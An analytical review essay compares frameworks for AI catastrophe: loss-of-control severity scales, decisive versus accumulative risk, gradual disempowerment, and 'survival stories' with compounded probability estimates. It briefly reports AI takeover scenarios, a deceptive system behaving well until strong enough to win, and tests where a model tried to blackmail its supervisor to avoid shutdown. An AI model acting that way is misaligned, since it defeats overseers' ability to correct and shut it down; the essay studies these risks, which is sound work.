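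Each scenario gets the same score for severity and persistence because one dollar figure sets both. All twelve points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and a single axis would show the same information. Stix and colleagues justify this by arguing that the published scenarios give little detail about persistence and that the two are nearly equivalent in these cases. They leave scenarios where severity and persistence differ for future research.

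In Critch's flash wars, automated weapons could do enormous damage in minutes and then have nothing left to destroy. A program that copied itself across the internet might be impossible to remove but do little except waste electricity. Safeguards against a flash war would have to be in place beforehand because there would be no time to intervene, whereas people could spend years trying to remove the program. A chart with independent scores would separate the two cases, but a cost estimate might rank them close together or in the wrong order.

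The estimates also measure different things. The $120 trillion estimate for a pandemic multiplies deaths by $50,000 and excludes lost production. The estimate for biological weapons released by terrorists uses the economic cost of COVID-19, $14.4 trillion, and excludes the value of the lives lost. At $50,000 a life, $14.4 trillion would correspond to 288 million deaths, far more than COVID-19 caused. The estimate for the conflict with China covers disrupted trade but not the direct costs of fighting, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge makes it conservative.

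The original stories are vague enough to allow very different estimates. The Playbook compares one pandemic story, in which a "significant number of people could die", to the Black Death, and the other, in which the weapons throw "the world into chaos", to COVID-19. Swapping the comparisons would be almost as reasonable. For the cybersecurity system, the estimate runs from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, depending on whether the damage to the whole United States resembles Hurricane Sandy's damage to New York and New Jersey or Hurricane Maria's damage to Puerto Rico.

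For most scenarios these uncertainties don't affect the class, because Bounded loss of control runs from $1.4 billion to hundreds of trillions. The email assistant is an exception. Stix and colleagues assume it gives an anxiety disorder to an extra 1 percent of American adults, or 2.74 million people, at a medical cost of $2,305 each per year. If the figure were 0.2 percent, the annual cost would be about $1.26 billion and the scenario would be a Deviation.

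None of the twelve scenarios in the Playbook costs less than $1.4 billion, and Stix and colleagues infer from this that researchers do not use "loss of control" for smaller incidents. The inference has some support, because the Hawley–Blumenthal definition would have let small incidents through the second filter. But they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that have little reason to describe an incident as small as a deleted database. Stix and colleagues also give a better, practical argument for excluding small incidents, which is that officials may stop taking the term seriously if they hear it every time a chatbot misbehaves.

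### What the filters leave out

Stix and colleagues call Bounded loss of control the focal point of scholarly discussion because eight of the twelve scenarios belong to it. But five of those eight come from just two works, three from Kalra and Boudreaux's blog post and two from TASRA. Five works contain a Bounded scenario and four contain a Strict one, with TASRA counted in both groups. These numbers are too small to show whether researchers discuss Bounded or Strict loss of control more.

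The third filter, which removed 28 of the 40 scenarios, also favours scenarios whose harm is easy to measure. Extinction passes easily because everyone dies and everything of value is lost. If AI systems slowly take over the courts or the news media, the harm is hard to quantify, even if the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues warn that this bias may distort the results, and in some cases they decided that any single figure would be meaningless.

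Permanent disempowerment is the most important omission. The Playbook excludes it as too uncertain for the method, although the 130 works include *Gradual Disempowerment*. The Playbook's appendix lists how to quantify disempowerment that does not end in extinction as an open question. Better data would not be enough to answer this in dollars, because if AI systems took permanent control and kept people healthy and rich, the economic damage might be zero or even negative. That outcome could still be an existential catastrophe, which belongs in the top right corner of the chart, but the Playbook's method would put it at the bottom left.

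Other measures might work better for some scenarios. Stix and colleagues suggest scoring the effect on each person's health from 0 to 1, or measuring wellbeing. Either measure would make pandemics and wars easier to compare, but wouldn't show that people had lost the power to run their own affairs if they were still content.

### Whether loss of control is inevitable

The Playbook's one claim about likelihood does not depend on the twelve scenarios. Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability, access and authority to cause a Bounded or Strict loss of control if something goes wrong. They think something almost certainly would go wrong eventually. Every deployment would be "a roll of the dice", because systems could malfunction in unforeseen ways even if researchers solved alignment.

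The conclusion is right if the risk stays constant. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such event within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year as engineers learn from smaller failures, the chance over all time is less than 2 percent. So to show that a disaster is inevitable, the argument needs a reason to think the risk won't fall quickly, as well as the claim that malfunctions can't be ruled out. Stix and colleagues give one when they point out that AI systems and their uses keep changing, which creates new risks as old ones disappear.

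The Loss of Control Playbook combines Bounded and Strict loss of control throughout this argument. The probability of a $2 billion accident is surely much higher than that of human extinction, so a reader cannot take "loss of control is likely" as a statement about existential risk.

### Two later papers

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues narrow the concept to make it testable. They define loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. They consider only active cases that no human intended and in which the system seeks power, meaning that it acquires resources and resists interference because this helps with almost any goal. Agent-4 fits this description well, but TASRA's email assistant does not because it doesn't seek power.

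Uuk and colleagues summarise the Playbook's three degrees but describe Bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence. In the Playbook, Bounded events are difficult to contain, and all eight score as high on persistence as on severity. The chart has no points that combine high severity with low persistence. A reader who sees two axes can easily assume that the classes differ on both.

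For their own work, they chose eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate, and assessed 19 experimental studies of them. Three of the authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered its full scope and would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

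This cautious verdict covers only the models in the studies, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, more than a year before the paper appeared. Uuk and colleagues stress that it does not apply to more capable models. They also doubt that the evidence can ever become strong for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test might itself cause the disaster. One would therefore expect weak evidence whether or not the danger is real. Their method can reveal poor experiments, but it offers little reassurance that the danger is absent.

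Chin, who devised the seven dimensions for describing AI risks, also co-wrote *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The paper objects that the literature, including the Playbook, discusses losing control without first defining control. It defines control broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats control over AI as useful only as a means to that ability. Its example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry.

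On their account, being in control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of observing the world, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the system they rely on must have compatible goals. Control can fail at any of these points, and disruption alone can make people lose it without an AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause a loss of control, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time.

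This definition helps with cases that the dollar scale misses. In the race ending of AI 2027, humans first lose the ability to observe what Agent-5 is doing and then stop making their own decisions. By this definition, they have lost control well before anyone dies, even though the economy is growing. But the definition also covers cases ranging from a faulty app disrupting one person's plans to the end of human self-government, so it would still need something like the Playbook's degrees to separate them.

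Chin and colleagues also argue that control is relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it. In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee can set goals for the world and achieve them with Safer-4's help. Most other people have no say in those goals.

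## Sudden takeover and gradual loss of human power

Stix and colleagues sorted disasters by how they end, but how they build up also matters. A government that prepares for one overwhelming attack may miss a series of smaller harms that together do as much damage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the first danger decisive risk and the second accumulative risk. A related argument, gradual disempowerment, is that people could permanently lose power without any attack or collapse.

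### One blow or many smaller harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University starts from the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity. Her main example of this decisive risk is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. The example assumes that a very intelligent system can have any goal, however trivial, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources.

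In accumulative risk, AI causes many smaller disruptions over time. None of them threatens humanity by itself, but together they weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Researchers usually discuss these disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance, discrimination and job losses, under AI ethics. Kasirzadeh objects to treating them as separate from existential risk.

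Suppose a power grid has five spare stations and loses one each year to cost-cutting. At first, a cyberattack that disables three stations would not cause a blackout. After three years only two spares remain, and the same attack would cause one. Someone who studied only the attacks would not see that the danger had grown.

Kasirzadeh examines such cases using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce behaviour that none of them would produce alone. Researchers have also used it to study financial crises and climate tipping points. In her account, a disaster begins with a small disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model, which spreads to whatever depends on that model. The disturbance grows because other systems build on the faulty output or because its effects return to their source and start another round. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes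 abruptly.

She concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. In one of her feedback loops, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that each do local damage |
| How it spreads | Into every important part of society | Along particular connections between parts of society |
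| How it grows | Each gain makes the AI system stronger and harder to stop | Separate harms interact, and each makes it harder to recover from the next |

Decisive and accumulative catastrophes can both end suddenly, so a better test than speed is whether the final event would have done the same damage to a healthy society. A virus that would kill everyone whatever the state of society is a decisive risk, while a cyberattack that ends civilisation only because trust and the economy have already broken down is an accumulative one. Many cases would fall in between, such as a misaligned AI system that succeeds partly because years of disinformation have left governments unable to cooperate. Kasirzadeh allows that there may be causal pathways outside her two types.

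Grey and Segerie use "decisive" and "accumulative" more narrowly, to subdivide systemic risk. Their accumulative risks include the concentration of power, mass unemployment and enfeeblement. Kasirzadeh's standard example of decisive risk is a takeover by a single misaligned superintelligence, which Grey and Segerie classify under misalignment rather than systemic risk.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when people rely on AI assistants for advice and company, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

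By then the harms have been building up for years. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs with incompatible technology.

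The collapse then happens in these steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI-driven manipulation, crash. Protests and riots break out.
3. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that attempts to restore order fail.
4. Minor faults in AI systems become serious in the turmoil and spread to healthcare and communication networks.
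5. Every country is busy with its own crisis, so nobody organises a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. The systems that civilisation depends on fail together, and it may never recover.

The middle of the story explains well how distrust makes it much harder to recover from a blackout, even though it doesn't cause one. The beginning and end are less convincing. An attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for any society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier damage contributes. At the end, Kasirzadeh says the collapse could be irreversible but doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. The new pathogens might have been a reason, but they play no part in the final sequence.

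Kasirzadeh uses the year 2040 and the percentages to set up the thought experiment, not as predictions. Her diagram of the two kinds of risk has no units on its time axis because she considers the timing uncertain.

### Why society has served people so far

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human power that needs no triggering event. Society could keep working, and even grow richer, while people lose their influence over it.

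Their argument starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that none of these systems can run without human work and thought, so all of them have had to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

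Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy things because they earn money doing work that others need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to different ones. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, workers may have nowhere to move, and companies will have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insist on human oversight will lose to firms that don't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which will increase the need to replace them.

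In a milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off through investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to meet basic needs, even though virtual entertainment might be abundant.

Culture has also depended on people. Harmful ideas can survive for a long time, but an ideology that destroyed its followers would usually disappear with them. If AI systems create ideas and pass them on among themselves, an idea could spread even while it ruined people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and mostly harmless example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions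 of it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers gave governments a reason to pay for schools, and in South Korea and Taiwan this schooling helped bring about democracy two generations later. Rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might also ignore its citizens. It could also automate its police and army, replacing people who can now refuse orders or decline to defend a government.

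### How one loss speeds up another

Using a part of society that still serves people to correct the others can create new ways for people to lose power. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can then buy food, but they depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the solution to the economic problem creates a political one. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would also have more power over what they believe.

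Influence can also spread in harmful directions. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and the media to win laws and public attitudes that favour more automation, which then increases their profits. The tobacco industry similarly spent money to influence politicians and public opinion for decades.

As in passive loss of control, no AI system has to plan this or disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself and think it could plausibly lead to extinction.

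Kulveit and colleagues cite the Production Web as a match for their scenario. They extend the idea to culture and the state, which matters because people might otherwise expect governments to stop a harmful economy.

### Whether the damage would be permanent

Humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisation, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could reach everyone, but not why it would last. COVID-19 is also an awkward example because societies recovered from it.

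In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics instead compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks gradually become more fragile, nobody notices or corrects this, and a shock then causes a crisis because the banks share the same weaknesses. No single bank causes it by manipulating the world economy. This is a good model of how accumulative risk builds up, but economies recover from financial crises too.

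Kulveit and colleagues give a better argument that the loss of human power would be permanent. People can rebuild after a war because the economy needs their work and the state needs their cooperation. If neither needed them, they would have no way to recover. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions have a reason to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, and that people eventually lack the expertise and social standing to challenge AI systems' decisions.

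This argument depends on AI staying cheaper and better than people at nearly everything, including the use of force. The loss would be reversible if a government could still switch off the systems without causing intolerable harm. That harm would probably grow every year, as it does in the Production Web, so a loss that was reversible at first might become permanent within a decade or so.

Another objection is that handing decisions over to AI may be good. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI system might handle difficult problems better and give people more effective control over their situation, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, similarly does not treat deference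 to AI as harmful in itself. The harm depends on whether, for example, the deference distorts someone's view of reality or leads to value judgements that are not authentically their own.

The objection works against anyone who counts every delegated decision as a loss, but it works less well against Kulveit and colleagues' main argument, because an AI system that faithfully serves a company may still act against the interests of everyone else. A population that can't replace the systems that govern it has lost a great deal, even if those systems govern well at first, while a patient who follows a computer's sound medical advice has lost little if they can get a second opinion.

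### Whether people would notice and resist

A gradual loss of human power seems to leave time to respond. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* contrasts it with AI takeovers and AI-assisted coups, which people may notice only when it is too late to stop them. If gradual disempowerment causes problems one at a time, people could deal with each as it appears.

But people who judge by income and safety might at first see years of improvement. In a simplified economic model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A state run largely by AI might have less crime and better public services.

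Vredenburgh gives another reason why a warning might not come. A serious AI accident could persuade the public to support a ban on dangerous systems, as accidents at nuclear power stations have turned people against nuclear energy. But a social system that weakens slowly may have no such accident until it is close to collapse. Before the financial crisis, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks researchers need similar tests for the damage AI does to social systems, but nobody has yet worked out how to run them.

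Even people who understood the danger might never find the right moment to act. Suppose each of 1,000 decisions to deploy an AI system independently adds a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe. Each deployment has clear benefits and almost no risk, so it is easy to approve, but together they create a risk of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid very serious harms that are sufficiently likely. Vredenburgh points out that applying this principle could justify approving each deployment separately and rejecting the whole set. The same problem can arise with decisive risk if developers release a long series of slightly more capable models.

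These replies show only that people might fail to notice or act, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that failure is inevitable. They consider intervention possible and propose, among other measures, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues. But they warn that these measures would probably only delay the process, because the more a rule reduces companies' profits, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that restrained AI could also lose power to countries that did not.

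### A future with more conflict

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios underestimate resistance. According to Jedlička, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In their feedback loops, one harm reinforces another. Jedlička wants scenarios to also include negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that reduces it.

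Job losses caused by AI could produce such a reaction. The Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters in the United States have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their autonomy. Highly skilled professionals might be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

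Beliefs about AI could matter as much as its actual effects. A sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who blame AI for redundancies may turn against it even if the real cause was bad management.

Countries may also take different paths because their institutions differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Early choices can then become hard to reverse. Jedlička compares these choices to Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks.

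Personal relationships with AI could lead some people to defend their AI companions politically out of attachment, and others to rebel because they feel the systems restrict their freedom.

Jedlička therefore proposes modelling the future as branching pathways. Some end in the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and others in regulation, revolt or war. The paper takes its title from one kind of branch, in which a "social singularity" could come before a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a threshold at which AI progress transforms the world, and a social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold to arrive. If the upheaval stopped AI development, predicting a technological singularity would have prevented it.

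Both papers say little about organised resistance, as the criticism claims, but their scenarios are less smooth than it suggests. Kasirzadeh's story includes riots and wars, though these only make things worse, and her diagram of accumulative risk has a zigzag line to allow for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution directly and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress it.

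The history doesn't settle the matter either. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Nineteenth-century workers also had power because factories and armies still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that source of power. Resistance would have the best chance early, while people can still withhold needed work, but rising wages might also give them the least reason to resist then. Jedlička concedes that a revolt could fail and strengthen the existing order, and gives no probabilities for the different branches.

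### Why AI 2027 has a climax

Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, both predate AI 2027 and so do not cite it. Kasirzadeh posted the first version of her paper in January 2024 and the final one in January 2025, the same month *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Kulveit and colleagues do cite a 2016 essay in which Scott Alexander, later a co-author of AI 2027, discusses automated corporations that form self-sufficient parts of the economy.

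Jedlička cites AI 2027 three times, first among conventional accounts of sudden takeover and then as an example of a scenario about conflict between the United States and China. The third time, Jedlička writes that such a scenario "may be closer to reality" than the gradual ones, because in AI 2027 countries develop AI at different speeds and confront each other. The praise is for AI 2027's geopolitics, and Jedlička doesn't assess the scenario's dates or say whether either ending is likely.

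AI 2027's race ending describes a decisive catastrophe, although people come to depend on AI long before the killing starts. One company trains one dangerous system, a committee votes on whether to keep using it, and an attack follows. The scenario format suits this kind of risk because each event can have a date, and removing one might change the outcome.

In an accumulative catastrophe, no single event need matter much. If 1,000 deployments each add a little risk, a story can describe a few of them but can't single out one as the cause. The many possible interactions between harms also make it hard to choose a plot. Any of Kasirzadeh's five kinds of harm could worsen any of the other four, which gives 20 possible effects, not counting those that involve three or more harms. She keeps her own story manageable by ending it with a cyberattack, which gives it a climax that an accumulative catastrophe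 need not have.

Readers may take a catastrophe more seriously if it makes a good story. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that the threat of a single catastrophic event is easier to imagine and communicate than harms from widespread daily use, which are less visible and may get less attention.

Forecasters can still put dates on a gradual process. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. He placed most of that probability, 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. These predictions don't depend on any particular sequence of events.

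Such a forecast would be easier to check if it predicted measurable quantities. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular culture that people still create, and the complexity of legislation. A forecaster could predict each of these for every year until 2040. Readers would know early on if the predictions were wrong, but they could not tell from the numbers alone when the loss of power had become permanent. Kulveit and colleagues list where that threshold lies as an open research question.

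## AI survival stories: classifying the ways catastrophe is avoided

The taxonomies described so far sort disasters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), instead sort the ways humanity could avoid one. The three philosophers start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

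If both premises are true, AI will destroy humanity, so at least one must be false in any future where humanity survives. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways each premise could fail and call these four possibilities survival stories.

| Survival story | Premise that fails | Why humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 1 | Extremely powerful AI is too difficult to build |
| Cultural plateau | 1 | Humanity bans the research |
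| Alignment | 2 | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity |
| Oversight | 2 | People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to |

Cappelen and colleagues answer the objection that stories about AI catastrophe are speculative by arguing that stories about survival are speculative too. They say that anyone confident of survival should explain which survival story they expect.

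"AI Survival Stories" considers the next few thousand years. In the paper, "destroying" humanity includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. An AI system is "extremely powerful" if it is able to cause one of these outcomes.

### AI that never becomes powerful enough

AI may avoid a technical plateau by speeding up its own development until it reaches superintelligence, as it does in AI 2027. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be able to destroy humanity. Critics argued in 2023 and 2024 that larger language models would never learn to plan, or would run out of human writing to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues think such limits might matter for decades but probably not for millennia. If there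 is a technical plateau, nobody needs to do anything to prevent extinction, and safety researchers can concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation.

A cultural plateau requires a ban that lasts for thousands of years. It might forbid only AGI, or all machine learning, or even programming languages. A ban is hard to achieve because governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, AI is very profitable, and each developer keeps the rewards of racing while everyone shares the risk. It also becomes harder as people come to depend on AI.

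Cappelen and colleagues consider accidents one of the most plausible routes to a ban. The accident would have to be serious, clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could fix. Nuclear accidents have made it much harder to build reactors, but road accidents kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned cars. None of the historical examples has held back a technology for a thousand years.

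"AI Survival Stories" recommends "accident leveraging", which means being ready to use an accident to bring about a ban. In the paper's example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody imposes a ban. By 2040, developers have built a system that can get past the same technology, and it destroys humanity.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that it is probably wrong to let people suffer serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come. There may also be no warning, because a deceptive system could behave well until it was strong enough to win. They would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. This might mean speeding up automation in the short run, because workers are less likely to organise when job losses are gradual.

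In *Responses to Critics* (December 2025), Cappelen and colleagues reply that they support using accidents but not causing them. The moral objection still has some force, because their original paper suggests that supporters of the idea may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to licensing AI systems beforehand, since liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that anger about jobs would produce a worldwide ban, because the Luddites failed and unhappy workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy.

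### Powerful AI that doesn't destroy humanity

In the alignment story, AI systems don't have to be kind. They only need to have no reason to destroy humanity, perhaps because they care about nothing but abstract mathematics. Cappelen and colleagues see several obstacles:

- Companies want AI workers that will help them against their competitors, so the systems will have goals that conflict with some people's interests.
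- Like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a system that is indifferent to humans may still compete with them for resources and resist their control.
- If a harmless system flew off into space, its developer would build another that stayed and worked.
- The main alignment method they discuss, training a model on human ratings of its answers, doesn't look strong enough.

This story calls for technical research. It also suggests treating AI systems as partners, perhaps with legal rights, so that they have less reason to fight.

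In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that conflict need not lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone doesn't show that they will wipe out humanity. Power is useful for almost any goal, but a father who wants some power to look after his children doesn't always want more. The argument against alignment needs the stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system would do best to seek power even if this destroyed humanity. Svarc also finds the evidence of failed alignment weak. In one cited example, a model asks an unnecessary question before working out a sum.

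Cappelen and colleagues respond that countries can deter each other because they have comparable power, whereas people could hardly deter a superintelligence. They also cite newer evidence, including tests in which a model tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These tests are better evidence of misalignment, but they don't show that misalignment leads to destruction, the step Svarc finds missing. Cappelen and colleagues can accept some doubt about that step because they only need to show that alignment isn't almost certain to succeed.

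If powerful AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, survival depends on oversight. People would need to detect a plan to do so, perhaps with a lie detector that reads a model's internal states, and then stop it, perhaps with a shutdown button. Every safeguard has weak points, since the person watching can miss something and the button can fail. Keeping the total risk below 5 percent over 3,000 years would require an average yearly risk below about 1 in 58,000.

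AI could help people build better safeguards, which might lower the yearly risk. But Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to outpace the safeguards from time to time, and enough of these dangerous periods would eventually lead to disaster. They also expect developers to respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one. If oversight is humanity's best hope, it needs heavy investment in tools for detecting and disabling misaligned AI.

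### Calculating the probability of destruction

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and disaster happens only if it gets through all of them. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of four probabilities:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, if technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails, if both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails, if the other three fail)

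If each of the four stories has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues work through five imaginary people's estimates of the chance that each story succeeds, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
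|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Moderate disagreements about each story compound into an enormous disagreement about the risk of destruction. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance of success, so their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this factor to the chance of survival, where the optimist's 99.99 percent is only about three times the pessimist's 34.39 percent. They also miscalculate the risk of destruction for someone who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance of success, putting it at 24 to 81 percent. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or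 about 32 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues mainly conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5 percent or so. If the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of emerging. To keep the risk of destruction below 5 percent, alignment and oversight together must then work more than 75 percent of the time, because 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. They consider this a demanding requirement, but two safeguards that each have a 50 percent chance of working already reach 75 percent. The argument is good against people who think the danger is negligible, but weaker against someone who estimates it at 3 or 4 percent.

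### Overlap and dependence

Two stories can be true at once. For example, powerful AI might be both impossible to build and illegal. This overlap doesn't affect the calculation, as Cappelen and colleagues explain with the example of a castaway. Two companies might each send a boat. If both do, it doesn't matter which one rescues the castaway. To estimate the risk of remaining stranded, the castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't.

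Dependence between the stories matters much more. Imagine someone who thinks that either the strong optimist or the pessimist is right, with a 50 percent chance of each. Averaged over the two, every story has a 50 percent chance of success, which seems to give a 6.25 percent risk of destruction. The correct answer is the average of the two people's results:

(0.01% + 65.61%) / 2 ≈ 33%

The risk is five times higher because the failure of one story is a sign that the pessimist is right, so the others will probably fail too. The formula gives the right answer only if the estimator accounts for this when moving from one story to the next.

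Real failures could be connected in this way. If researchers don't understand how AI systems work, both alignment and oversight become less likely to succeed. *Against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined several 90 percent chances of failure into 59 percent. A commenter raised a similar objection, expecting errors in the separate estimates to be correlated.

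Dependence can also lower the risk. A ban that collapses after thirty years has failed as a cultural plateau, but Sterri and Skjelbred point out that even a temporary ban gives researchers more time to work on alignment and oversight. Someone who treats a failed ban as no ban will underestimate the chance that alignment succeeds. Oversight can help alignment too, as in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where catching a misaligned system gives the company a chance to build an aligned one.

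Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that because of the relationships between the layers, even someone with no idea which stories are likely should give destruction a higher probability than it first seems. The result depends heavily on how that person divides up the possibilities:

- Treating each of the four stories as a coin toss gives a 6.25 percent risk.
- Treating the five outcomes, meaning the four stories and destruction, as equally likely gives 20 percent.
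- Treating each of the two premises as a coin toss gives 25 percent.

All three are ways of expressing complete ignorance, so none of these numbers is evidence about AI.

### Other ways to survive

The four stories don't cover every way to survive. Cappelen and colleagues mention that AI systems might try to destroy humanity and fail every time through luck, that people might upload their minds and merge with AI, or that God or aliens might intervene. They treat divine or alien rescue as a special case of oversight, and merging with AI as a special case of alignment.

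A more serious gap is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which can defeat the others. *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) argues that people could survive in such a world without overseeing any of the systems, because the systems would hold each other back. This may be similar to why no human has destroyed humanity so far. No individual has the power, and large groups that wanted to would struggle to coordinate.

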